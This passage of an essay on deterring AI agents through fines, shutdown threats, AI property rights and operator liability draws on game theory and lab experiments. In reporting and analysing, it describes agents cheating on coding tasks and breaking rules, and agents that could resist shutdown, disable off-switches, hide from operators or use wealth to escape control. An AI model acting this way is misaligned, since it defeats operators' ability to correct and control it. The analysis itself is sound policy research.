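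The company these assistants worked for would have paid the fine, and they weighed that loss because the prompt told them to keep the company's costs down. Fining the employer can therefore deter them, but only while they put keeping costs down first. When an employee mentioned an urgent deadline, under the same neutral wording and weak fine, every model's compliance fell to 9% or less.

There is little evidence from outside the laboratory. *Deviant Machines* (2026), a study of AI incidents, found nothing in its record that corresponded to classical deterrence, in which an offender anticipates a sanction. But incident records are unlikely to show deterrence, because when a threat prevents a violation, there is usually no incident to record.

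### What an AI agent has to lose

An AI agent is completely judgment-proof by the ordinary test. It owns nothing, so its wealth w is zero, and so is the largest expected fine, pw. In most legal systems the question of fining it does not arise. O'Keefe (2025) points out in *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* that the law imposes duties on persons, so an AI agent currently has no more legal duties than a cow.

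A developer can still shut an agent down or retrain it, but whether this is a penalty depends on the agent's goals. An agent that aims only to finish today's task loses nothing if it is deleted tomorrow, and an agent with many identical copies may lose little when one of them stops. Shutdown or retraining is a penalty for an agent that must keep running unchanged to achieve its goals.

Even such an agent will not be deterred if it expects to be shut down anyway. Suppose it values continued operation at 100, and a violation would gain it 10, which it keeps whatever happens. Let s be the chance that the developer replaces it even if it complies. If the developer detects half of all violations and always responds with shutdown, the expected cost of violating is

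(1 − s) × 0.5 × 100.

When s is 10%, this cost is 45 and the agent complies. When s is 95%, it is 2.5, and the violation is worthwhile.

Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue in *AI Rights for Human Safety* that s will be close to 100% for any advanced system whose goals differ from its owner's. A company whose system shares 40% of its goals will want to replace it with one that shares 80%. Further sanctions then add no deterrence, for the same reason that Stigler's thief, who already faces the loss of a hand, might as well steal more.

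Promising not to shut the system down is not a reliable way to lower s. Salib and Goldstein doubt that people could make such a promise credible, because they would be tempted to break it as AI systems improved. The threat of shutdown is also dangerous, because an agent that cares enough about shutdown to be deterred by it has a reason to hide from its operators or disable the off-switch.

### Giving AI systems something to lose

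Salib and Goldstein therefore propose letting AI systems own property, make contracts and sue for damages. They begin with a game in which humans and an advanced AI system each decide whether to attack the other, by trying to disable it permanently, or leave it alone. The numbers in the game are illustrative.

| | AI attacks | AI leaves humans alone |
|---|---|---|
| Humans attack | 1,000 each | Humans 5,000, AI 0 |
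| Humans leave the AI alone | Humans 0, AI 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and end up with 1,000 instead of 3,000. Contracts change this by making peace more valuable. For example, people could give an AI system computing power in exchange for a new medicine, and both would gain from each trade. In this table, each side would do better by answering peace with peace only if it expected future trade to be worth more than 2,000. Trade makes peace possible but doesn't guarantee it, because each side would still attack if it expected the other to.

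If AI systems own property, ordinary penalties also become possible. A court could impose fines that rise with the severity of the violation, or bar a system from some kinds of business. This would restore the marginal deterrence that is missing when every violation leads to shutdown.

One objection is that assets are a form of power, since an AI system could spend its money on computing power, political influence or weapons. Salib and Goldstein accept this and suggest capping what the system may do with its property. The caps would forbid it to improve its own abilities without human oversight or to invest in weapons or influence, and it might also have to keep records of how it used computing power. Salib and Goldstein would base the penalty on how much a violation helped the system escape control, since there may be no harm yet to measure. This bases the penalty on gain, as an absolute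 cap requires, but the penalty would still have to be multiplied by 1/p.

But the probability of punishment may fall as an AI system grows richer. Suppose a violation is worth $10 million to a system that owns $20 million and has a 60% chance of being punished. The largest expected penalty is $12 million, which is enough to deter it. If the system grows to $200 million and uses its money to cut the chance of punishment to 4%, the largest expected penalty is only $8 million. Giving the system assets strengthens deterrence only as long as its wealth rises proportionally faster than the probability of punishment falls.

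Salib and Goldstein reply that rights would rarely make matters worse. A weak system could do little with the money, and an extremely powerful one could attack successfully with or without it. For systems in between, they consider conflict almost certain without rights, so at worst rights would delay it and give the AI time to grow stronger. This reply depends heavily on the game. If people could keep such a system under control, or if it had no wish to attack, giving it wealth could create a new danger.

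Someone else could hold the assets instead. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) suggests requiring agents to have registered capital or insurance, held in something like an escrow account. Like the bonds that Texas requires from oil producers, this money would be available to victims, and the agent could not spend it to gain power. However, an agent may not care about money it can never use. To deter the agent, the account would have to pay for something that served its goals, such as more computing time after a period of good behavior.

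A court would also need to know which AI agent to punish, because fining the wrong one would not deter the one responsible. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, imagine an assistant that makes 17 copies of itself to improve a home internet connection and consults models from several other companies. Months later, investigators find that one of the agents broke into a defense contractor's network, but some of the agents no longer exist and nobody can tell which one did it.

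Their solution is a company that humans own and AI systems run. It would hold money and computing power in its own name, and only agents with its digital certificate could act for it. Arbel and colleagues expect the agents in charge to share control only with agents that have the same goals, since any other agent might waste the company's resources or expose it to fines. Companies that chose badly would run out of money, and over time each surviving company would behave like a single actor with assets to lose. This is a prediction about a market that does not exist. As Arbel and colleagues acknowledge, the human owners could also take everything out as dividends, leaving the company with as few assets as the New York taxi firms.

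### Sanctions on the operator

The alternative to punishing an AI agent is to punish the person or company that runs it. According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), Gillian Hadfield and Andrew Koh contrast tying every agent to a legally responsible human with making agents legal persons that own assets.

An operator usually has more to lose than an agent and can change how the agent behaves. In the simulated town, the operator could have rewritten Anchor's profile. In the coding tasks, a short instruction stopped the cheating. Among the purchasing assistants, overall compliance ranged from 43.5% to 89.5% depending on the model. A company facing a large enough fine would therefore have good reason to test several models before choosing one. It could also choose an agent designed to refuse illegal actions, as O'Keefe et al. (2025) propose, and so rely less on whether the agent responds to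 the threat of punishment.

Arbel and colleagues argue that operator liability will not be enough. Some operators will be abroad, impossible to find or unable to pay damages. Others will take reasonable care and still fail to foresee what an agent does, and checking every decision would defeat the purpose of delegating. They compare relying on operator liability alone to a law that punished Walmart for an employee's murders but never punished the employee. The comparison understates operators' control over agents, because an employer cannot rewrite an employee's goals or test a copy of the employee in a thousand situations before hiring. It is more persuasive for agents that run for months with little supervision or have escaped their operators.

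Sometimes the operator itself breaks the rules. In the last of the town experiments, the agents belonged to three organizations, and the one that ran the platform cheated. It let its own agents commit 71 crimes, erased them from the log, and filed 55 false reports against other organizations' agents. All 55 reports succeeded. Agents filed 42 complaints and none succeeded, not even the 15 from the cheating organization's own agents. Punishing agents would have achieved nothing here, because the operator cheated through code it controlled. When the organizations checked one another's actions instead of relying on the host, the same tricks produced no crimes and no false convictions.

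Making agents liable could weaken deterrence if it shielded the companies behind them. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) warns that victims might be left to sue "assetless AI defendants" while the companies that profited paid nothing. A developer could place its riskiest work with an agent that owned very little, much as shipowners put each tanker in a separate company. Compulsory insurance would reduce this danger, and so would keeping the operator liable for whatever the agent could not pay.
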